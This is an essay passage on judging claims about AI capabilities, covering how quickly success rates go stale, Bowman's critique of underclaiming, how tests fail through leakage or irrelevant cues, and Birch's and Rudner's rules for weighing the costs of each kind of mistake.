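Success rates go out of date quickly. In January 2026, a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems showed success rates of 1% to 2%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. That October, OpenAI reported at least partial solutions to 9% of about 4,000 open problems. The two sets of problems differ, so the change does not measure progress exactly, but the January figure would have been a poor predictor of the October result.

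Evidence of failure also reaches readers late, when the models it describes are no longer the best. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) randomly sampled ten conference papers that analysed language models. None of them studied a model released after summer 2019, and half studied only BERT, from 2018. The median delay between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. BERT scored slightly below chance on one test of common sense, while a newer model, DeBERTa, scored 96%.

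Other researchers then make the findings sound more general. Bowman gives the example of a 2017 study that fooled reading-comprehension programs by adding misleading text. By 2019, newer programs made about half as many errors on the same material, but later papers still cited the study as evidence about "current" systems.

Old cases are more useful for learning how checks go wrong. A machine can still score well because somebody is helping it, the answer has leaked or an irrelevant cue gives the answer away. The Clever Hans case is almost no evidence of how often a claim made in 2026 is true, but Pfungst's test still works. In terms of Bayes' rule, a reader needs recent cases for the base rate, but can use much older ones to judge how often a false claim passes a given check.

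Even that second figure can change. A public test becomes a weaker check as its answers spread into training data, and colloquial Finnish stopped being a good sign of a human writer once a model could write it.

### What each mistake would cost

People often have to act before they are sure, and then it matters which mistake would be worse. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2017), in *Animal Cognition and Human Values*, works out a rule for scientists who advise on animal welfare. If *p* is the probability that an animal has some mental state, they should advise as if it does when

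*p* / (1 − *p*) > cost of wrongly crediting it / cost of wrongly not crediting it.

The harm of each mistake is how much worse off it leaves the animals than the right decision would. If scientists wrongly assume that octopuses feel no pain, researchers may legally cut off their limbs without anaesthetic, whereas the opposite mistake does the animals little harm. Birch therefore thinks credible evidence of pain should be enough, even if it is inconclusive.

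Birch does not think crediting animals with feelings is always the safer choice. In one experiment, cows' heart rates rose as they learned to open a gate by pressing a button, which may mean they enjoyed learning. If farmers install such puzzles everywhere and the cows don't enjoy them, the puzzles may cause stress, so he would wait for stronger evidence.

The same reasoning applies to machines. Suppose a software company hears that a new AI system can break into its product, and a hospital hears that a new AI system gives good treatment advice. Each gives the claim it hears an 82% chance of being true. An unnecessary repair would cost the company $10,000 and an ignored weakness $1 million, so it should make the repair at any probability above about 1%, including 82%. If wrongly trusting the system would be 20 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the hospital should wait, because 82% is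 below the 95% it would need to act.

The possible damage should not change the 82% itself. If testers raise the figure because a break-in would be terrible, and the company also weighs the damage when it decides, the damage counts twice. Birch similarly leaves human interests out of the scientists' calculation because other people already represent those interests in policymaking.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. This is a good objection to bare verdicts such as "safe" or "capable". Testers can largely answer it by publishing a probability, or the results and the pass mark, so that people for whom a mistake would be more or less serious can make their own decisions.

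Bowman gives a practical reason not to slant the evidence. Researchers who worry about a harmful system may be tempted to stress its limits, hoping that companies will not use it. But a company that sees the system working well will stop trusting those researchers, and may then ignore their accurate warnings that the system treats some people unfairly.
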